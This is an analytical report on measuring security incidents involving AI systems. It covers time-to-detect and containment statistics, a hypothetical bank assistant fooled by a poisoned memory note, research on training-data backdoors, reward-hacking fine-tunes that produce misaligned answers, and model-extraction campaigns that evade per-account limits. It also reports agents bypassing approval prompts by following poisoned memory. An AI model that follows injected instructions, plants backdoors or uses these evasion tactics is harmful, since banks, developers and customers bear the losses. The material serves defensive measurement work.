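At the bank, withdrawing the refund tool stopped the payments, but the false note was still in the assistant's memory. If the note had also contained an instruction to email customers' addresses to the thief, the assistant would have kept sending them, and the bank would have been wrong to record a containment time of 1 hour. Requiring a person's approval for each refund might not have worked either. In tests by Microsoft's attack team, people ignored approval prompts, and agents bypassed the prompts by following instructions in a poisoned memory.

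Removing a poisoned document can also take several steps. Assistants often search a document store using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage, so engineers have to rebuild the embeddings after deleting the document.

NIST's current incident response guide, SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025), separates responding from recovering. In the Coalition for Secure AI's version for AI systems, responding includes containment, such as swapping in a safe copy of the model or revoking leaked keys, and eradication, or removing the root cause. Recovering means rebuilding or retraining from a trusted starting point and testing the result before full service resumes. A single "response time" for the bank's fraud could therefore be 1 hour or 2 days, depending on which of these steps it covers.

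Fast containment can also destroy evidence. If staff wipe the memory first, they may never learn which invoice the note came from or what other instructions the note contained. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including of the model's weights and the document store. But copying takes time, and a team whose bonus depends on its time to contain has a reason to skip it. The bank would probably do best to withdraw the refund tool first, which destroys no evidence, then copy the memory, and then clear it.

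Investigators can face a further delay if they use AI models to study the attack. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that the models' safety rules may block analysis of malicious text. They suggest arranging access to an alternative model in advance, for example one that runs in an isolated environment.

Verifying a fix is slow because the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Suppose the bank's logs suggest that the invoice trick worked in 20% of sessions. A single clean rerun after the fix is weak evidence that the fix works, because 80% of reruns would have been clean anyway. The bank needs 14 clean reruns in separate sessions, since an ineffective fix would then have less than a 5% chance ofCpassing them all (0.8^14 is about 4%). The bank also has to rerun its other tests, because Meghnagi and colleagues stress that a change to a prompt, filter or model can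 alter behaviour that seems unrelated. For example, a fix that stops the thief might also block genuine refunds.

A bank that rents its model may have to wait for the supplier to repair it. Recording that wait separately would help the bank see which part of its recovery time it can shorten itself.

### Cases that haven't finished

Suppose the bank found four compromises after 1, 2, 3 and 10 days. A fifth was still undetected on day 90, so on that day the bank would have reported, in good faith, a mean time to detect of 4 days. Staff came across the fifth only later. Including it raises the mean to at least (1 + 2 + 3 + 10 + 90) ÷ 5, or 21 days.

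The median, or middle value, of all five is 3 days, whether the fifth compromise lasted 90 days or 900. The median therefore describes a typical case well but is a poor guide to losses, since the longest compromise may well have cost more than the other four together. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends publishing the median and the 90th percentile beside the mean, reporting each severity level separately, and counting a reopened incident only once.

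Late discoveries make recent periods look better than they were. If the bank finds half of its compromises after 1 day and the other half after 100 days, the true mean is 50.5 days. But a report written at the end of a quarter about the compromises that began in that quarter can include only the quick discoveries, so its mean will be 1 day. Last year's figures now include the slow discoveries, so detection would seem to have become much faster even if nothing had changed.

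Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They use a survival curve, which gives the share of cases that haven't yet ended after each length of time. Suppose the bank has discovered five compromises and recovered from three of them, after 2, 4 and 7 days. It is still working on the other two, which it discovered 5 and 12 days ago. The standard method, named after Kaplan and Meier, recalculates the share each time a case ends:

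| Days since discovery | Cases still being followed | Recoveries that day | Estimated share not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The case that is 5 days old is included in the first two rows and then drops out, because nobody knows yet how long it will last. By this estimate, the median recovery takes 7 days, and 30% of recoveries take more than 12. The mean of the three finished cases is only 4.3 days. A curve based on five cases is very rough, but it is less misleading than that mean. The method assumes that the unfinished cases are like the others at the same age. This would be false if staff marked the hardest cases as "passed to supplier" and stopped following them.

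A survival curve can't correct detection times in the same way, because the bank can't list its undetected compromises as it can its unfinished recoveries. Planted attacks solve this problem because the testers know when each one began. Suppose they stage 20 successful compromises and wait 30 days. Staff find 8 within a day, 4 more within a week and another 2 by day 30. The share still undetected is 60% after a day, 40% after a week and 30% after 30 days. Calculating a mean would require guessing how long the last 6 would have stayed hidden, and "30% still undetected after 30 days" is probably more useful to the board. However, real attackers may use tricks that the testers don't know.

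### Whether a lower mean is real progress

Even with complete data, a mean time may not reveal whether a team has improved. Davidovič examined this for Google in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping large online services running. He simulated an improvement in recovery times using the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a random draw many times to show how much results vary by chance. The incident data came from three companies, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to slides from a USENIX conference talk. He concluded that such mean times are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

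His incidents were failures of online services, but the statistical problem is the same for attacks. The next table assumes that the bank's containment times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. The table shows the chance that the mean does not fall from one period to the next even though the team has become faster.

| Compromises in each period | Team is 10% faster | Team is twice as fast |
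|---|---|---|
| 4 (a month at the bank) | 44% | 17% |
| 12 (a quarter) | 40% | 5% |
| 48 (a year) | 30% | Less than 0.1% |

With 4 compromises a month, a 10% improvement is only slightly more likely than not to move the monthly mean in the right direction. To raise that chance to 95%, the bank would need nearly 500 compromises in each period, or about ten years' worth. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest reporting detection and containment times to the board by scenario, which is sensible because a data leak and a false refund need different responses. But this makes improvements even harder to detect, because if the bank's 48 compromises a year are split evenly among four scenarios, each has only 12.

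Some engineers have concluded that companies should stop using mean times. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, considers this a mistake, based on his experience with cybersecurity data. He uses simulations to find how many incidents are needed to detect a change reliably. De Vesine and Luck, who gave a talk on incident metrics for the software company Datadog, warn that for rare events, mean recovery times and raw counts produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives". They add that engineers can't just tell managers not to use these metrics and have to offer something better.

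The table suggests that a yearly mean can reveal when a team has become twice as fast, so it is worth calculating after a major change, such as introducing automatic containment. A 10% change since last month is mostly due to chance, so it gives a manager little reason to praise or blame the team.

### Published times and readiness

No large study appears to report detection and containment times for attacks on AI systems separately from other breaches. *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025) used invented scenarios because companies had disclosed so few breaches involving AI. The bank therefore has no good benchmark for its 6 days, and a general average for data breaches would include stolen laptops and ransomware.

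Recent figures on attackers' speed are easier to find, though most concern ordinary software. In its 2026 summary, Microsoft puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw "in the wild" to a working attack below 24 hours. This figure is a KRI for defenders because it limits how long they can safely take to install a fix, but it doesn't measure how fast anyone detects or contains an attack.

The same summary puts the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its exploitation at less than ten days. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, but it measures the time from publication to an entry in the company's catalogue of exploited flaws. That period ends only when VulnCheck learns of the exploitation, and the median covers all the flaws added to the catalogue in half a year, including older ones.

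Other claims about speed are too vague to use as indicators. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, a news article about the full report, says that AI has helped attackers shorten data theft, the search for passwords and movement through a network from "days to minutes". Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), a web page that introduces the report, says that parts of the attack chain have shrunk "from days to seconds". Neither claim includes a median or identifies the attacks it covers. The summary also gives a median of 5.3 hours between the start of a container, a self-contained package of running software, and the first attempt to exploit it. This figure is more useful because both ends of the interval are clear. A company that plans to secure a new assistant the day after putting it online should expect an attempted attack before then.

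ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71% of organisations had run no exercises for AI incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Only 3% had mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions) for such incidents, and 30% had not started work on their response.

These exercises also cover AI-assisted phishing and fraud, so the share of organisations that have never rehearsed an attack on their own AI systems is probably higher than 71%.

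Real incidents are too rare to provide enough containment times, but exercises can supply them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussions of attack scenarios, as well as technical drills in which staff practise containment and measure their response times. Suppose the bank's staff need 12, 15 and 20 minutes to withdraw the refund tool in three drills, and 3 hours in a fourth because the only engineer with permission is on holiday. The mean is 57 minutes, which is not close to any of the four times. The 3-hour result is the most useful because the bank can fix its cause the same day by giving a second engineer permission.

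Response times in drills are usually shorter than in real attacks, since staff often know that a drill is coming and the testers tell them which tool to withdraw. Surprise drills at night or over a weekend would be more realistic.

### Attacks that finish in minutes

Abid and Nanda argue that mean times to detect and recover are poorly suited to attacks that can reach their goal in minutes or seconds. Suppose hidden text makes the assistant pay 50 refunds of £240 to one account in three minutes. If the team cuts its time to contain such an attack from two hours to ten minutes, the dashboard will show a large improvement, but the bank will still lose the full £12,000.

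Several other measures have been proposed. Containment latency is the time from detection until the attacker loses access to AI tools. Detection coverage is the share of the attacker's AI-related actions that the company's systems detect and log. The forensic coverage score is the share of the records needed to reconstruct the attack that investigators can still retrieve.

Abid and Nanda tried these metrics on two scenarios in which intruders misuse a company's AI tools. In one, a thief with a stolen password gets an AI office assistant to write 45 phishing emails in the name of the chief financial officer. Containment takes 65 minutes, and only 30% of the necessary records are available because the company didn't log the thief's prompts. In the other, a former contractor uses AI to process more than 200 legal documents, and the firm cuts off his access 22 minutes after detection. They rate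 this time as moderate, although anything over 20 minutes is poor on their scale. They based the scale on expert judgement and acknowledge that it needs testing against real incidents.

Detection and forensic coverage are useful additions because they don't depend on speed. Containment latency doesn't solve the problem, because the paper's scale rates 10 minutes as good and the thief with the 50 refunds needs only three minutes.

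A better answer is to limit the damage an attacker can do before anyone reacts, and to measure that limit. If the bank allows each account at most £1,000 of refunds an hour, the thief can get four £240 refunds, or £960, in the first hour. If nobody notices for six days, he can collect that amount in each of 144 hours, for a total of £138,240. The limit therefore works only with fast detection or an automatic stop, which blocks an account when it reaches the limit and keeps it blocked until a person has reviewed it. A thief with 20 accounts could still get £19,200 in the first hour, so the bank also needs a combined limit for all new accounts.

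The bank can test such a stop with staged attacks and record how much money leaves before the stop takes effect, what share of attacks it fails to stop, and how often it blocks genuine refunds. If it works in all of 50 staged attacks, the 3 ÷ n rule still gives an upper limit of 6% on the true failure rate. The automatic stop's time to contain, measured in seconds from the first harmful action, is also worth tracking because every refund that gets through adds to the loss.

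Conventional time measures are still informative for slower attacks. The thief who planted the false note in the assistant's memory needed six days to collect £2,880, and earlier detection would have saved most of it. According to SecureWorld's *Decoding the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft found that the defender's response time is the biggest factor in the final damage once an attacker has got in. Microsoft's 2026 summary adds that attacks run by AI are still few and people still direct most complex intrusions to a meaningful extent. Responding minutes or hours faster can still matter in intrusions directed by people.

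Time to recover matters however fast the attack was, because customers may have to wait for their money until the assistant is working again. An automatic stop can contain an attack within seconds and still leave genuine customers without refunds for a week. A bank that rewards staff only for fast containment encourages them to set the limits very low and switch tools off at the slightest doubt. Reporting the time to recover and the number of needless stops alongside the time to contain would show how this affects customers.

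## Indicators for data poisoning, model copying and weight theft

Data poisoning, model extraction and weight theft often have no definite date, amount or victim when they happen, unlike a fraudulent refund. Suppose that in January someone adds planted text to 300 web pages. A developer collects the pages in March and trains a model on them in June. A bank starts using the model in October, and a thief first types the trigger phrase the following February. The bank could date the compromise to any of these five months, but it would lose money only in February.

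Copying a model leaves the original working as before. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), extraction doesn't typically threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of an AI service. Many security teams define incidents by those three properties, so a developer that does so could face an extraction campaign of millions of queries and record no incident. Weight theft also leaves the original weights in place, and the thief may never use the copy in public.

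Organisations that worry about these attacks therefore measure how much an attacker could reach. They also measure coverage, the share of their data, models or systems that a safeguard applies to.

### The origin of data and models

The most common coverage measure for poisoning is the share of training examples whose source, collection date and later changes the organisation can trace. If the bank trains its assistant further on 40,000 sample conversations and can trace 39,600 of them, the share is 99%. One contractor could still have written all 400 untraced conversations.

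Data from a known source can also be untrustworthy. A developer can trace every sentence it takes from Wikipedia, but anyone can edit the site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. A more informative indicator would be the largest number of examples that any single outsider could have written or changed.

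For models and datasets from other organisations, the usual measures are the share that staff have scanned and the share with a valid digital signature. A scan of a model file can find hidden code that would run when an engineer opens the file. It generally can't find a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger, because the backdoor is spread through the weights. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data. The bank should therefore report scans and signatures separately from tests for backdoors. It should also name the models that staff haven't checked, because a coverage figure of 90% doesn't show whether an unscanned model sorts canteen feedback or issues refunds.

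### Why the percentage of suspect data misleads

An obvious KRI for poisoning is the percentage of training data that looks suspect. It would have clearly revealed the road-sign attack that Schröder and Breier measured, which altered half of the training images, but it may miss recent attacks on language models, which need to alter far less of the data.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a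 trigger phrase and then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A developer tracking the percentage of suspect data would therefore see it fall by 95% between the smallest model and the largest, although the attack worked equally well on both.

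Even a limit that looks strict allows far too much poisoned text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an alarm set at 0.1% of the largest model's training text wouldn't go off until the text contained about 155,000 of them, over 600 times the 250 that the attack needed. Random checks wouldn't help much either. If reviewers sampled a million documents from that text, they would have about a 20% chance of drawing none of the 250.

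The results were similar for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack worked.

The study gives a good reason to track the number of suspect documents instead of their percentage, but it doesn't justify setting an alarm at 250 documents. The planted behaviours were simple, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that companies normally apply afterwards. In another experiment, with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

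The number of poisoned examples isn't enough by itself, because their effect can depend on the rest of the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

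The percentage of suspect data would have fallen from 100% to less than 5% while the backdoor went from ineffective to effective. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, and it still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

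Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave it unclear whether German goes with Michael or with number lists. Training on those lists alone links it mostly to the number task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only remaining link. In a simple regression model, they calculate how much of the planted behaviour appears after the trigger as

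L = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ p + c ÷ (a + q × n))

The number of poisoned examples is p, and the number of clean ones is n. The value of q ranges from 0 for clean examples of an unrelated task to 1 for clean examples of the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. The experiments fit this pattern. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, or removed the names from all the prompts.

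A second experiment is closer to what a developer might do by accident. It used examples in which a model games the grading of its work, under a system prompt that tells it to care only about passing the grading script. Developers use such prompts in the hope that the model won't cheat without them. A model trained on 970 of these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When ordinary answers made up 80% of the 970 examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as before training, so a routine safety test would not have detected the problem.

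Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and purpose-built data. One of the models, Gemma, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened a planted behaviour. Clean data may therefore strengthen an attack, weaken it or make little difference, and a team can't tell which from the percentage of suspect data. Training only on a suspicious batch to test it may also give a falsely reassuring result, so the team should test a model trained on the final mixture.

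### Results of backdoor tests

Testing the final model with ordinary prompts is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. It could answer a million ordinary prompts normally and still have a backdoor that works every time it is triggered.

A more useful indicator is how often testers find backdoors that colleagues have planted. Suppose the bank's engineers plant a different backdoor in each of 20 copies of its model, and testers who don't know the triggers find 12. Their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. If the same testers then find nothing in the live model, the bank can estimate that they would have missed a similar backdoor about 40% of the time.

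Testers may not need the exact trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' second experiment, a prompt that resembled the original but didn't mention cheating still led to misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Even a small rise in the rate for one family of prompts is therefore worth investigating, even if the rate is well below the bank's limit.

### Signs that someone is copying a model

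Model extraction is often called distillation, the ordinary technique of training one model on another's answers. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but they try to detect outsiders who distill their models without permission.

The easiest indicator to calculate is the number of queries per account. In a joint advisory on Chinese companies' copying of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) tell developers to compare each account's usage with its subscription. They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for traffic on the scale of a large company.

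Attackers can stay below any limit per account by opening more accounts. Suppose a developer investigates accounts that send more than 500 queries a day, and an attacker sends 50 a day from each of 2,000 accounts. The attacker gets 100,000 answers a day, and none of the accounts is investigated. If the developer notices that the accounts are spread evenly across 40 payment cards and adds up the queries for each card, it will find 40 groups that each send 2,500 a day. The number of queries per group of linked accounts is therefore a much better KRI than the number per account, although it depends on how well the developer can find links. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes linking accounts by shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing.

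Similar prompts can reveal a connection between accounts that share nothing else. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are hard to explain as normal use. For a group of accounts, a developer could measure the share of prompts that nearly match prompts from supposedly unrelated accounts. This would produce some false alarms, for instance when 500 employees of one company use the same template.

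Smaller organisations can use these indicators too. Google Threat Intelligence Group says a competitor might want to copy a model tuned for financial analysis.

### The campaigns that companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most figures on model copying. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven such companies.

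| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not included | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not included | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
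| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not included | No count | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. But extraction didn't necessarily grow 12-fold, since the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. The counts also include different things. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and at least Moonshot passed Claude's answers off as its own model's. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, so the total may be larger than the training data the company obtained.

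Estimates for a single campaign can also vary widely. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes an earlier letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's campaign had produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day in the September report. The campaign may have grown in June and July, or Anthropic may have connected more accounts to it after writing the letter.

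Anthropic's figures also show how little the volume per account reveals:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, as described in the letter | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
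| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

An alarm set at 200 exchanges a day would flag the average account in the first two rows but not in the other three. A busy programmer could easily have more exchanges in a day than Moonshot's average account did.

In its February report, Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

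Anthropic's logs don't record everything that happens to Claude's answers after they are sent. Some services that resell access to Claude save and sell their customers' conversations, and SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. The original queries came from people who wanted the answers, so no measure of volume or similarity would have flagged them as extraction. The same resellers also serve several companies at once, which makes any count by company less certain. For example, Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had connected to Alibaba.

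Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign in which an attacker used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The attacker instructed the model to reason in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attacker wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but doesn't name the attacker or say how many accounts were used. More generally, it attributes extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world.

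OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences. This is evidence that attackers are adapting, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's or Google's counts.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check its logs. The US agencies make similar accusations against five of the same seven companies and add a sixth, StepFun. Their advisory says that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

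The number of accounts a developer has banned is a poor KPI for its response, because attackers replace them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. The time a campaign takes to regain its previous volume after a ban would be a more useful measure.

The share of extraction attempts that fail can also be misleading. One company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a campaign may have achieved its purpose even if the developer stops it halfway.

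### Access to the weights

The useful indicators for weight theft measure who and what can read the file. Suppose a developer has given 40 employees permission to read its best model's weights. An automated program that moves the weights between data centres can also read them, and another 150 engineers can edit that program, so 190 people could obtain the weights. Counting only the permissions would give 40, and would still give 40 if the company hired more engineers and the total rose to 300.

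Many developers also limit how much data can leave the computers that store the weights. The limit can be turned into an indicator:

shortest time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ outbound data allowed per day

If the file is 2 terabytes and each computer may send out 10 gigabytes a day, copying it from one computer takes 200 days. A thief who controls ten computers needs 20 days, or 5 days if they also compress the file to a quarter of its size, which loses some quality. The company should therefore set a limit for all the computers together, calculate the time for a compressed file, and compare the result with its time to detect. Five days is enough if staff usually notice unauthorised transfers within an hour, but too short if they review the records once a month.

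In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4, it said it had limited outbound traffic in this way and had more than 100 security controls. The number of controls is an implementation measure, which doesn't show how long a theft would take or how many people can read the weights.

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a system can probably stop:

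| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The levels make it easier to compare companies' goals, and Campos and colleagues use level 3 in their example of a required safeguard. But a level is a judgement about attacks that mostly haven't happened. A company can take every recommended measure and still overlook a password that gives access to the weights.

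Intrusion exercises test this more directly. The company hires testers to try to obtain the weights, or a harmless file stored beside them, and records where they started, how far they got, how many hours they needed and whether staff noticed. The starting point matters because testers who begin with an employee's laptop bypass several safeguards that an outsider would face. These exercises are expensive, so companies run few of them. If three attempts in a row fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63%, even if all three were equally good. How far the testers got is therefore more informative than the success rate.

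### Inventory and logging coverage

All of these indicators depend on the organisation knowing which AI systems it has and keeping adequate records of them. Inventory coverage is the share of its AI systems that are listed in its inventory, and logging coverage is the share with logs good enough to investigate an attack.

Suppose six of the ten AI systems on the bank's list have good logs, so logging coverage is 60%. Those six include a translation tool and an assistant that summarises meetings, and together they take 20,000 actions a month that could move money or release customers' data. The other four, including the refund assistant, take 180,000. Measured by these risky actions, coverage is only 10%. If the refund assistant accounts for 150,000 of them, logging it would raise coverage from 60% to 70% by number of systems and from 10% to 85% by risky actions. A manager with a target for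 the number of systems logged would have no reason to start with the refund assistant, which may well be the most work to log.

The 60% also leaves out systems that aren't on the list. If employees have connected another five without telling anyone, the true figure is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Measured coverage will fall when the bank discovers them, although finding them makes the bank safer. To estimate how many remain unknown, the bank could compare two independent lists, such as software purchases and network traffic, as it did for undiscovered compromises.

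Each system also has many parts that an attacker could tamper with. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components of a typical system, based on platforms from Uber and Google. The components include the data store, the labelling process, the training program, the model file and the database that holds older versions. A bank that logs only the component that answers users covers one of the 15, and would have no record of someone changing labels or replacing a model file. The list predates today's agents, so the bank should add its assistant's memory and connections to tools.

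Logs also have to go back far enough. In the example of the planted web pages, the thief first used the trigger 11 months after the developer collected the pages. If the developer deletes its collection records after 90 days, nobody can find out which pages contained the planted text or which other models were trained on them. For poisoning, a system should count as covered only if its records go back to the collection of its training data and the organisation keeps them for as long as anyone uses the model.

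## What the indicators say about AI risk

The bank tracks attacks on its assistant to protect its customers' money. Some researchers want developers of the most capable models to use similar numbers to decide when a model has become too dangerous to release or train further. Campos and colleagues propose setting thresholds in pairs, so that a higher risk indicator requires stronger safeguards. In a forum post about the proposal, SaferAI, the organisation behind it, suggests two indicators similar to the bank's: the percentage of interactions in which users have jailbroken the model, and the number of incidents after release.

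### The case for attack indicators

A developer can estimate how many jailbroken conversations its model had last month and decide in advance what to do if the number rises, although nobody can observe the probability that the model will contribute to a disaster. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. For example, a developer that agreed in March to restrict its model at 5,000 jailbroken conversations a month will find it harder to argue in September that 8,000 are acceptable.

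An outside auditor could also check a number by drawing a sample of conversations and repeating the count, which isn't possible with a promise to keep risk "acceptable". According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published safety framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical threshold would make violations easier to establish.

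The developer still has to choose the right indicator. Campos and colleagues list the number of jailbroken interactions per month as a measure of safeguards (a KCI), while SaferAI's post lists the percentage as a measure of risk (a KRI). Suppose a model's monthly interactions grow from 100 million to 400 million in a year, while the percentage that are jailbroken falls from 0.01% to 0.005%. The safeguards have probably improved, but the number of jailbroken interactions has doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 a month, so twice as many forbidden answers reach users. The percentage seems better suited to judging safeguards, and the number to judging harm. SaferAI acknowledges that thresholds should depend on how a developer deploys a model and how many copies may run, and says it left this out for simplicity.

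Both figures depend on a detector. Because jailbreaks are rare, the detector's false alarms could easily outnumber the real jailbreaks it finds. An auditor would have to check the detector as well as the total.

Indicators from live use can also help developers correct earlier mistakes. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers should add safeguards if language models cause more than a certain number of real cybersecurity incidents, because the pre-release risk estimates may have been too optimistic.

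### Whether security indicators predict losses

A threshold reduces risk only if the indicator is connected to later harm. Researchers have looked for such connections in ordinary computer security, and some of the results seem to be the opposite of what one would expect. *STRisk* (2024), a paper on predicting data breaches, cites work by Sen and Borle in which companies that invested more in IT security had a higher risk of a breach.

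Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, explain how this can happen even if the security works. A company's losses depend on its defences, how interested attackers are in it, and how much it has exposed to them. Companies that expect more attacks also tend to spend more on security.

Suppose that each year attackers compromise 40% of banks with weak security and 20% of banks with strong security. They are less interested in bakeries, and compromise 4% of those with weak security and 2% of those with strong security. Strong security halves the risk in both industries. But if 90 of 100 banks have it and only 10 of 100 bakeries do, the totals are misleading:

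| | Banks compromised | Bakeries compromised | Share of all companies in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong security** | 18 of 90 | 0.2 of 10 | 18.2% |
| **Weak security** | 4 of 10 | 3.6 of 90 | 7.6% |

Woods and Böhme found that once studies account for threat and exposure, security indicators help to explain which organisations attackers compromise, especially if a study uses several indicators. An analyst who ignored the industry would wrongly conclude that strong security more than doubles the risk.

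*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that compare organisations' security measures with what later happened to them. The best predictor was the attack surface (everything an attacker could reach), followed by how quickly an organisation installed security patches. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary functions, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. The ratio for the next most effective measure was 2.92. Coalition, an insurer, found that customers with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim.

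An organisation's size accounts for much of its attack surface. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017) found that, among companies that host many customers' websites on shared machines, the numbers of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as fraudulent websites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. For the bank, this suggests that the number of outsiders whose text reaches the assistant and the number of tools the assistant can use may predict losses better than many measures of its safeguards.

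The same safeguard can also look more or less effective depending on what researchers measure. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, reduced the risk of account compromise by 99%. But among the eleven measures Marsh tested across whole organisations, it had the weakest association with fewer claims. The review suggests that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's large clients may face more capable attackers. A prompt-injection filter could likewise stop nearly all test attacks but barely reduce a company's losses if some of the company's AI assistants run without it.

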